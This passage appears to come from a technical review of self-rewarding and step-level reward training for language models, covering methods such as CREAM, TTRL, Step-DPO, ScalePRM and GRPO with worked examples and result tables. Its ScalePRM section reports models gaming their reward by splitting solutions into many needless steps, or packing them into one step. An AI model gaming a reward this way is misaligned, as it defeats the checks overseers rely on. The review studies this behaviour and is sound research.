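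Measuring the gap requires no training, which is useful because training can raise a score for reasons unrelated to judging. Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt, had a model judge each one, and compared the accuracy of the approved responses with that of the full set. When they did train models on the approved responses, two improved more in the first round than the filtering could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

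On two mathematics benchmarks, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models under nearly every judging method. Recognising the right answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as giving it, and on these questions the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of them correctly.

Even when outputs are easy to check in principle, a model has to be able to do the checking. A finished sudoku grid is far easier to check than to fill in, but on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models had a useful gap. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not help the 7-billion-parameter version. Song and colleagues suspect that models have seen plenty of mathematical checking in their training data but little checking of sudoku.

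The gap also shrinks as a model trains on its own judgements. On grade-school problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single responses became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many samples was right went down, probably because the judge can't recognise some rare correct answers and training removes them.

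When one model judges another's responses, the gap widens as the judge becomes more capable and narrows as the writer does, because a more capable writer's remaining mistakes are subtler. An easier way to improve self-judging is to combine several judging prompts. When Song and colleagues kept only the responses that passed three different checks, the gap for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model rose to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single check.

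### Training the judge as well

In the original loop, the new preference pairs train the model to write responses, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs that train it to judge. The model writes eleven judgements of each response and selects the response whose scores vary most. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing that response's judgements two at a time and deciding which follows the scoring rules better. It makes each comparison in both orders because models tend to favour an item for its position. The best and worst judgements form a DPO pair.

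The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues. Before any self-rewarding rounds, this model won 25.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, after a statistical correction for length. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised this to 35.5%, and four rounds with judge training raised it to 39.4%. Both runs used the same kind of length control during training, so the extra four points come from the added judge pairs. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the run with judge training scored 29.1% and the ordinary run scored 27.3%, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure.

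The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. On 170 pairs of responses, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% after ordinary self-rewarding, a difference of about eight pairs. In a second test, each model picked its own best and worst responses for GPT-4 to compare. The model with judge training led by five to seven points in the first two rounds, but the two methods were level at the end.

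The judge pairs were used only in those first two rounds because the meta-judge had become biased. It chose the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate a good response from a better one.

The second fix was to control length. The method picks the shortest of the responses that score close to the top as the preferred response, and the longest of those that score close to the bottom as the rejected one. Switching this off in the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding made responses about 3% longer and lowered the length-corrected win rate slightly, from 35.5% to 34.7%. The effect may be larger over several rounds.

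One experiment replaced the model's own judgements with those of Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model four times its size. The win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the full method. The researchers suspect that Starling favours long responses.

### Discounting inconsistent rankings

Self-rewarding always labels one response as preferred and another as rejected, even when the two are equally good. DPO then treats an arbitrary choice as a real preference, and later rounds build on it. *CREAM* (Wang, He et al., 2024) addresses this by having the previous round's model rank the responses as well.

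Both models rank the same responses. Five responses make ten possible pairs, and if the two rankings agree on eight of them, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. Training then uses

$$\mathcal{L} = C \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C) \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term is the DPO loss with the preference reversed. It disappears at $C = 1$. At $C = 0.5$ the two terms balance, so training pulls the model towards having no preference. The algorithm averages $C$ over all the prompts in a round, so it weakens every pair by the same amount instead of weakening the doubtful ones more.

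CREAM scores responses with the implicit reward, using the starting model as the reference, because models of around 7 billion parameters grade responses poorly when prompted to do so. In the paper's tests, training on such grades reduced performance in the first round.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common sense and grade-school mathematics, after two rounds of preference training.

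| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Self-rewarding with a plain penalty on large changes | 81.8% | 48.1% |
| CREAM with a fixed value of $C$ | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External reward model, helped by benchmark labels | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Plain self-rewarding made Llama-2 worse. CREAM prevented this but improved on the starting model by only about a point, and a fixed $C$ chosen by hand did nearly as well. Softening the preferences helped, but measuring consistency added little. For Llama-3, measuring $C$ scored two points higher than fixing it, and CREAM even beat the external reward model.

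Another ablation used the external reward model, instead of the previous round's model, to check the current model's rankings. After one round, this improved Llama-2's average by 1.3 points and made no real difference to Llama-3's. A model needs the external check only if it can't already rank responses sensibly.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong, because two versions of the same model can easily make the same mistake. By the last round, successive CREAM models agreed on about 92% of comparisons, but their rankings were right no more than 70% of the time.

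### Agreement and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's outputs by majority vote, without a judging prompt. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses.

The most common answer can be right even if most responses are wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 12 dollars to the pencil problem 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. With 64 samples, 12 will almost always win the vote. But if 45% of responses make the same mistake and answer 14, then 14 will usually win, which reinforces the mistake, and taking more samples will make this outcome more likely.

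Zuo and colleagues trained models on the benchmark questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a demanding school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a 500-question subset of MATH. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on the same subset. The Qwen model lost 1.4 points on graduate-level science questions. Because the training and test questions were the same, these results measure adaptation to a known set of problems, although the Qwen model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

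The trained model can do better than the vote it started with, because the vote improves as single responses improve, giving later rounds better labels. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote each round. It proposes checking the answers with an external tool, which makes the method less independent. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote discards information about every answer except the most common one, including correct answers in the minority.

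A vote requires answers that a program can compare. Confidence doesn't. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for "self-certainty", which measures how far its predictions are from a blind guess. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ of $|\mathcal{V}|$ possible tokens,

$$\text{self-certainty}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}| \cdot \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

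If the vocabulary has four tokens, predicting 25% for each gives a self-certainty of 0. Predicting 70% for one and 10% for each of the others gives 0.43, and predicting 97% for one and 1% for each of the others gives about 2.1. The reward for a response is the average over its tokens. The formula doesn't depend on whether the response is right, so a model that confidently writes 4 × 2 = 6 gets a high reward.

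Their method, Intuitor, replaces the usual reward in GRPO with this number. They also trained one model with rewards for correct answers and another with rewards for matching the majority vote. All three models started from Qwen2.5-3B and used the same 7,500 MATH problems and settings, so only the source of the reward differed.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH (500 questions) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting code output (CRUXEval) |
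|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers worked as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Rewarding self-certainty, the model's confidence in its own response, scored within about three points. Training on self-certainty transferred better to code, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer.

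Much of this gain may come from bringing out abilities the model already had. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 0.2% on GSM8K because its output was mostly repetitive text. Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%, and rewarding correct answers raised it to 74.7%. Neither reward could have taught it grade-school arithmetic from scratch using 7,500 problems, so it must have improved mainly by starting to write coherent solutions. This resembles the formatting effect Song and colleagues found.

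These gains may not last. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites documented cases in which majority-vote training collapsed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether a model can keep improving by raising its average self-certainty. It proposes comparing confidence across responses and using only part of the signal.

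### What has theory established?

All of these experiments used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so they don't show how much self-judging adds to a commercial system. A mathematical guarantee could apply more widely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a simplified version of the loop, which has no judging prompt and uses the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response as the reward.

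With this reward, an exact update takes each response's probability to some power greater than one, then rescales the results to add up to one. If three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, squaring and rescaling gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Each round makes the most likely response more likely but keeps the responses in the same order.

The theorem describes how quickly a model trained on finite data becomes sure of its favourite. Choose any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and count the model as unsure about a prompt if its most probable response has a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less. Let $u_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure after $T$ rounds, with $n$ sampled pairs per round. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

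$$u_T \lesssim \frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

$S$ is the same in every round, while $I_T$ reflects the initial model's influence. $\kappa_0$ measures the initial model's uncertainty. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response, so a probability of 0.001 on every prompt gives $\kappa_0 = 1000$. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal solution to each update. It also assumes that, on every prompt in every round, the most likely response has a probability of at least some $c > 0$ and leads the second most likely response by a margin $\gamma > 0$.

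The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The influence of the initial model, $I_T$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If $nc = 81$, each round divides it by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Fu and colleagues argue that this is why repeated self-rewarding can succeed where a single round starting from a weak model fails, and why performance rises quickly at first and then levels off.

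The assumptions limit how much that explanation can account for. Because $c$ is a minimum that includes the initial model, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. $I_T$ is therefore at most $S$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The assumption about $c$ is also hard to satisfy for long responses. A 500-token response has a probability below 0.01 even if every token has a probability of 0.99.

More importantly, the favourite response doesn't have to be correct. A model that converged on the answer that Maya gets 14 dollars back would satisfy the theorem as well as one that converged on 12. Whether self-rewarding improves accuracy depends on how often the model's favourite response is right to begin with, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

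## Does training on single steps beat training on whole responses?

Training on single steps has beaten training on whole responses in most published comparisons, by about one to ten points. But the step-level model usually had extra information, such as a reference solution or a label showing where the first mistake was. When both methods use the same judge, the result depends on how the step scores enter the reward, and one simple way of adding them made training worse. Theory gives little reason to expect a large advantage in mathematics. Results for agents, which act over many turns, are more encouraging but come from only two studies.

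### The step-level loss

A bakery makes 6 trays of 12 rolls. It sells 50 rolls at 2 dollars each and the rest at half price. How much money does it take? Suppose a model writes:

- Step 1: 6 × 12 = 72, so there are 72 rolls.
- Step 2: 50 × 2 = 100, so the first 50 rolls bring in 100 dollars.
- Step 3: 72 − 50 = 22, so 22 rolls are left.
- Step 4: 22 × 2 = 44, so the rest bring in 44 dollars.
- Step 5: 100 + 44 = 144, so the bakery takes 144 dollars.

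The right answer is 122 dollars, because the last 22 rolls cost 1 dollar each. Step 4 is wrong, and Step 5 adds correctly but uses a wrong number.

In step-level DPO, a training pair consists of two versions of one step. Here the preferred version would be "22 × 1 = 22" and the rejected version "22 × 2 = 44", while the problem and Steps 1 to 3 act as the prompt. Let $k$ be the number of the step, $s_{<k}$ the steps before it, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ the preferred and rejected versions. The loss is

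$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right]\right)\right]$$

The comparison includes only the tokens of the two competing steps, so training lowers the probability of Step 4 without directly affecting the rest of the faulty solution.

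The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the term $\Delta(y)$ in the whole-response loss splits into $\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_5$, with one piece per step. If the preferred and rejected solutions begin with exactly the same Steps 1 to 3, the pieces for those steps cancel:

$$\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = (\delta_4^w + \delta_5^w) - (\delta_4^l + \delta_5^l)$$

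| Training pair | Steps pushed down | Steps left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two whole responses, worded differently throughout | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | None |
| Two whole responses with the same Steps 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Two versions of Step 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |

DPO gives every remaining token of the rejected text the same weight. If each step has 20 tokens, the pair in the top row pushes down 100 tokens, of which only 20 belong to the mistaken step. The pair with a shared beginning pushes down 40, and the step-level pair 20. (Cancelling removes only the direct push. The same parameters produce every token, so training on Step 4 can still change how the model writes Steps 1 to 3.)

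Unlike ordinary pairs, step-level pairs therefore share a beginning and stop after one step. Comparing the top and bottom rows of the table can't show which of these differences helped. Comparing the bottom two rows would test the effect of step size alone.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) applied this loss to mathematics in *Step-DPO*. They collected solutions with wrong final answers, had people or GPT-4 find the first mistaken step, and let the model try again from just before it. When a new attempt reached the right answer, they paired its first step, as the preferred one, with the mistaken step. Training on about 10,000 such pairs raised accuracy on MATH by nearly three points for models with over 70 billion parameters.

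With the same number of pairs, Step-DPO beat whole-response DPO by roughly one to two points. This lead was modest, since MATH has 5,000 test problems and one point at these accuracy levels is about one standard error of the difference between two models. The step-level pairs also included the position of the first mistake, which the whole-response pairs lacked. Process-based self-rewarding and *STAIR* later made step-level pairs from the model's own scores. Work on mathematical reasoning has since moved largely from DPO to reinforcement learning, so comparing rewards is now more useful.

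### One judge, four reward rules

*ScalePRM* provides the most direct comparison of rewards, because it keeps the judge the same. The judge is the version of its process reward model that writes out reasons. It marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem, and varied the rule that turns the judge's output into a training signal:

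- **Verdict only.** Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, based on the final verdict.
- **Selected steps.** The rule starts with the verdict's advantage and sets it to zero wherever the step score disagrees. In the bakery solution, the correct Steps 1 to 3 get zero and Step 4 keeps its penalty. In a successful solution, only the steps marked correct get credit.
- **Summed steps.** Each step earns +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. After normalising these rewards across the group, the rule adds up those for the current step and all later ones. This sum makes up 20% of the final advantage, and the verdict makes up 80%.
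- **Blended average.** The whole solution gets one reward, which is 0.4 times the share of its steps marked correct plus 0.6 times the verdict.

| Reward rule | Average accuracy on three tests |
|---|---|
| Selected steps | 44.0% |
| Summed steps | 41.19% |
| Verdict only | 41.13% |
| Blended average | Lowest of the four |

The best-performing rule only removes credit or blame that a step doesn't deserve, and never adds extra credit. Summing the step scores made no difference.

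The blended average failed because the model could raise its reward by splitting its solution into more steps. Suppose the judge marks Steps 4 and 5 of the bakery solution wrong. Three of the five steps are correct, so the reward is 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. If the model splits each correct step into four smaller ones, 12 of its 14 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.34, even though the answer is still wrong. In one example from *ScalePRM*, a solution took 19 steps after 80 training updates and 39 steps after 270, with ordinary additions spread over several lines.

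Selecting steps doesn't prevent this by itself. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions grew even more, because the judge missed most of the mistakes in long solutions and so withheld little reward. The summed rule divides each step's reward by the number of steps, so without a penalty the model instead learned to put the whole solution into a single step and collect the full reward at once. In both cases, training taught the model to use its control over where steps begin and end.

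The 2.9-point lead for selected steps is also less reliable than it looks. The three tests are a 500-problem subset of MATH and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. With one attempt per problem, each AIME problem is worth 1.1 points of the average, so the lead amounts to fewer than three AIME problems. The paper's main results, which use one attempt per problem, imply an average of 45.1% for the verdict-only model on the same three tests. That is four points above its score in the reward comparison and slightly above the score for selected steps.

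Another experiment in *ScalePRM* varied the judge but used only its final verdict as the reward. The model averaged 33.5% when trained with a judge that didn't look at steps, 34.0% with one that marked the steps first, and 41.1% with one that also gave written reasons for each mark. These figures suggest that the reasons mattered far more than the step marks. But the main results imply about 42% for the model trained with the judge that marks steps without giving reasons, so the gap between 34.0% and 41.1% is uncertain too.

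### Mixing step rewards with answer rewards

In a GSM8K experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, Palandye and colleagues set the reward to $\lambda$ times the process reward plus $(1 - \lambda)$ times the outcome reward, and varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

| Weight on process reward ($\lambda$) | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
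| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% |

A program scored the steps by comparing them with GSM8K's worked solutions, so the process reward had information that the outcome reward lacked. The program also penalized solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference solution.

Sampling error on the test questions can't explain the ten-point lead for process rewards. The standard error of the difference is

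$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6373 \times 0.3627}{1319} + \frac{0.5375 \times 0.4625}{1319}} \approx 0.019$$

so the lead is about 5.2 standard errors. The 0.1 mix trails outcome-only training by 4.45 points, or about 2.3 standard errors. These calculations cover only the choice of questions. They leave out the variation between training runs, and Palandye and colleagues trained each model once. They describe their own differences as indicative, not statistically confirmed.

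Palandye and colleagues suggest that the 0.1 mix did badly because the two rewards gave conflicting signals, but GRPO's normalisation makes this less likely. If all five sampled answers to a question are wrong and their process rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, a weight of 0.1 gives total rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.58, 0, 0, 0 and +1.58, the same as with process rewards alone. So in groups where the outcomes tie, the mix trains the model in the same way as the best-performing method. In the other groups, the outcome reward has most of the weight. A conflict between the rewards could still do some damage there, but an unlucky run is at least as good an explanation, and a few repeat runs would show which is right.

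The study's results also cast doubt on whether process rewards taught the model to reason in better steps. On a sample of 45 questions, 64% of the process-trained model's steps earned the process reward, compared with 77% for the outcome-trained model and 79% for the model before training. The process-trained model's solutions were also further from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average instead of 3.6. The sample is small, but it's odd that the model trained directly on this measure scored lowest on it. The 0.9 mix did better, with 84% of its steps earning the reward and 60% of its solutions logically well formed, so a small outcome reward may have kept the longer solutions coherent.

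### Is learning from outcomes harder in theory?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards as the number of steps grows. They argue against the worry that credit assignment from outcome rewards takes vastly more data as solutions get longer.

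Their theorem concerns a learner with a fixed collection of past attempts. A state $s$ is the situation before a step, and an action $a$ is the step itself. The main assumption is coverage, which means that the data include every step a good strategy would take, in the situations where it would take them. A standard measure is

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often strategy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often this happens in the data. A small $C$ means that the data cover the strategy well.

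Covering individual steps can be far easier than covering whole solutions. Imagine a ten-step task with a good and a bad option at each step, where earlier choices don't change the later situations. If the data contain the good option half the time at each step, then $C = 2$ for each step, but only one attempt in $2^{10} = 1024$ takes the good option every time. A learner with step rewards can combine the good parts of different attempts, while one with only total rewards might seem to need a perfect attempt.

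Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that training on single steps doesn't beat training on whole responses, as long as step-level coverage is good. If a learner guesses a reward for every step, and its guesses add up to the right total on almost all past attempts, then the guesses also give good predictions for new combinations of familiar steps. This is because errors that cancel out along past attempts mostly cancel out along new ones too. When many attempts pass through the same state, what happens next doesn't depend on how they got there, so the data mix different beginnings with different endings. The totals can come out right across all these combinations only if the error on the beginning is nearly the same for every route to that state.

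Besides coverage, the proof requires that the total reward be the sum of step rewards and that the learner's set of possible reward functions contain the true one. A polynomial factor can also be large. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, a ten-step task would need a hundred times as much data. The theorem also covers only how much information the data contain, not how well GRPO or DPO uses it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

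The coverage assumption is a problem for language models because the natural state is all the text written so far. If two bakery solutions word the calculation of the number of rolls differently, they never reach the same state afterward, even if they agree on every number. Covering the last step of a solution then means covering the entire solution, and $C$ can grow exponentially with length. The theorem still holds, but it gives a useful guarantee only if the learner can treat differently worded solutions as equivalent. It fits better in settings such as board games, where different histories lead to the same situation.

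The paper also shows how to get step rewards from outcomes when rollouts are available. A step's reward can be its advantage, which here means how much the step changes the chance of success. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed from the end of Step 3 of the bakery solution, but only one of eight from the end of Step 4. The estimated advantage of Step 4 is 1/8 − 6/8, or about −0.63. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, so in principle a developer with an answer checker and enough compute doesn't need separate step labels.

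### The step credit already in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO already makes a rough version of this calculation. In their proof, they divide responses where they diverge. Each stretch of text that several responses share counts as a step, and its reward is the average outcome reward of those responses. This is like Math-Shepherd's soft label, except that the rollouts are the responses GRPO has already sampled. Replacing the outcome rewards with these step rewards doesn't change the training objective, provided that the loss weights all tokens in the group equally and the model makes one update per batch.

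Suppose GRPO samples six responses to the bakery problem. Three share the same Steps 1 to 3, and one of those three gets the right answer. The other three begin differently, and two of them are right. The group's mean reward is 0.5 and its standard deviation is also 0.5. The shared steps get a reward of 1/3, so their advantage is

$$\frac{0.33 - 0.5}{0.5} \approx -0.33$$

Training makes Steps 1 to 3 less likely, although they are correct, because the responses that began with them did worse than the group as a whole. The estimate is based on only three responses, so another sample could easily reverse it.

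The shared steps also appear in three responses, so GRPO applies the penalty three times. Sullivan and Koller consider this a flaw because it can push the model away from a good solution that shares its opening with several bad ones. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share it. This λ is unrelated to the mixing weight above. They tested λ-GRPO on two small models, with and without a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

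| Model | Penalty | GRPO, average of five benchmarks | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | No | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | No | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 10.0% | 9.7% |

On average, λ-GRPO also reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many updates as GRPO. Some of the benchmarks are very small, and the 7.4-point gain is measured against a GRPO run that scored below the untrained model's 51.8%. Even so, the step credit already present in GRPO seems strong enough to affect training. A small change to the loss may provide part of the benefit of step-level methods without a process reward model.

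How much this credit can replace explicit step scores depends on how much text the responses share. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no shared beginnings, but the paper counts even a single shared token, and many solutions start with the same word. The shared portion grew substantially during training as the model's responses became more alike. GRPO still can't separate the steps after a response diverges from the others. If only one response contains the faulty Step 4, its Steps 4 and 5 get the same penalty. GRPO also treats a reworded but equivalent Step 1 as a different step. An accurate process reward model could handle both cases.

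### Do long agent tasks differ?

For an agent, a step is usually one action, such as a search or a piece of code, together with the reasoning behind it. The environment responds after each action, so a step has a natural end and often some evidence of whether it worked. Agent tasks can also take many actions to finish, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome reward to a particular step. This suggests that step rewards should help more with agent tasks than with mathematics.

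In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code. They found that process reward models built for other kinds of reasoning made two characteristic mistakes. The models accepted code that ran without an error but gave a wrong result, such as a map missing the buffer zone that the agent reported drawing. They also gave low scores to useful exploration. For example, an agent that guesses a column name and gets an error gains information about the file, and often recovers on the next step.

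Their process reward model, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and can run code to check a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct, and 0 for one that it can't. The researchers first tested it by having it choose among solutions to tasks from DABStep, a data analysis benchmark. With 16 candidates per task, DataPRM's choices were right 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for majority voting and 29.1% for a 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained for mathematics. The mathematics model did worse with 16 candidates than with eight, when it scored 31.3%.

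The reinforcement learning experiment used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The reward was half the outcome and half the average step score. The resulting agent beat one trained only on outcomes on two further data analysis benchmarks, scoring 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench. With outcome-only training, the reward stopped rising after about 200 updates. By then, the model's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, had fallen to about 0.12. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept increasing.

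This experiment shows that information about steps helped, but it doesn't show that crediting individual steps did, because DataPRM's scores are averaged over the whole response and every action in it gets the same advantage. Part of the gain may come from having a finer-grained score. The researchers sampled only four responses per task. If an agent solves a task four times in five, all four outcomes are the same in 41% of groups, and those groups give no signal. An average of step scores usually breaks the tie. The reward resembles the blended average that encouraged step splitting in *ScalePRM*, although padding an analysis with needless code is more work than splitting a line of arithmetic.

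In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer medical questions by searching for evidence. They compared giving the agent one process reward for the whole episode, from question to answer, with giving it one for each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, judged the agents against 15 yes-or-no criteria for good evidence-based reasoning, which clinicians helped to write. These included whether the agent searches for relevant evidence and checks that it supports the claim. Both versions of the training also rewarded correct answers.

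| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome and episode-level process reward | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome and step-level process reward | 47.8% | 61.2% |

These are average accuracies on seven medical benchmarks, so the gains don't depend on the judge's ratings. Adding episode-level scores to the outcome reward barely improved accuracy, while adding step-level scores improved it by five to seven points. Episode-level scores can also break ties, so tie-breaking alone doesn't explain the difference.

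The step-level version, however, has another advantage because it compares each step with others that the agent took in similar situations, after retrieving similar evidence. It therefore compares a good search in a difficult case only with other searches in that case, instead of with every step in the group. This method relies on overlap between situations, which the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie requires and which is rare in free-form mathematical text. Measuring how much the comparison contributes would require an experiment that gives each step its own score but compares it with all the other steps.

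The gains were also uneven. For the smaller model, moving from episode-level to step-level rewards raised accuracy by an average of 10.6 points on the four benchmarks whose questions it had trained on, but by only 0.6 points on the other three. The larger model gained 5.2 and 3.3 points respectively. Nearly half of its overall gain came from one medical calculation benchmark, where accuracy rose from 41.6% to 56.5%.

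The benefit shrank when the researchers first fine-tuned the agents on successful examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Step-level rewards then beat outcome rewards by only 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one, and episode-level rewards now did slightly worse than outcome rewards alone. The agents had probably already learned from the examples much of what the step rewards would have taught them, such as when to search and how to use the results. The smaller model reached 47.1% with both examples and step rewards, slightly below the 47.8% it reached with step rewards and no examples.

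## Can the model score its own steps?

A model can score its own steps well enough to improve from the scores, but in every method below it also needs outside help, either labels from people and stronger models to learn how to judge, or access to correct answers or program tests during training. In most comparisons, training with step or token scores works better than whole-response training. However, some of the gains come from only a handful of test problems, and one of the newest methods made models worse at mathematics.

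### Choosing between six candidate steps

Because ordinary self-rewarding did little for mathematics, Zhang and colleagues had the model judge individual steps rather than whole solutions. They fine-tuned both the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on two sets of examples. One set had 28,889 worked solutions that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, had split into numbered steps. The other had about 4,200 comparisons, each with two candidates for the next step of a solution, a verdict on which is better and a written explanation.

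This fine-tuning produces the model M1. Each round of self-rewarding then has four stages:

1. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution.
2. The same model compares each candidate with the other five. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins.
3. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best one.
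4. Once the solutions are complete, step-level DPO trains the model on all the pairs.

Suppose the model has reached Step 4 of the bakery problem, where 22 rolls are left at 1 dollar each. Four candidates say 22 × 1 = 22 and two say 22 × 2 = 44. A good judge will score a correct candidate highest and a wrong one lowest, which makes a useful pair. But as in ordinary self-rewarding, the judge can also produce a pair from equally good candidates, because the method goes back a step only if all six scores are equal.

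Judging takes a lot of computation. Six candidates per step make 15 pairs, so an eight-step solution needs at least 120 comparisons, each with a written explanation. But no program checks the final answer during these rounds, so the method can use problems without known answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, using 400, 800 and 1,200 questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

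| Model and method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary self-rewarding | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, process-based | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, ordinary self-rewarding | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, process-based | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

The process-based method gained 4.4 points at 7B and 4.7 at 72B. The fine-tuning before it had a larger effect, raising the average from 36.1% to 51.3% at 7B and from 48.6% to 55.9% at 72B.

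### How solid is the gain?

Two of the six benchmarks are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, but each counts as much towards the average as MATH, which has 5,000. At 7B, these two tests supply 62% of the summed gain, which comes to six more problems solved. At 72B they supply 81%, or eight problems. Leaving them out changes the picture considerably:

| Model and method | Change from M1 to M4, all six benchmarks | Change without AIME and AMC |
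|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary self-rewarding | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 7B, process-based | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| 72B, ordinary self-rewarding | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| 72B, process-based | +4.7 | +1.3 |

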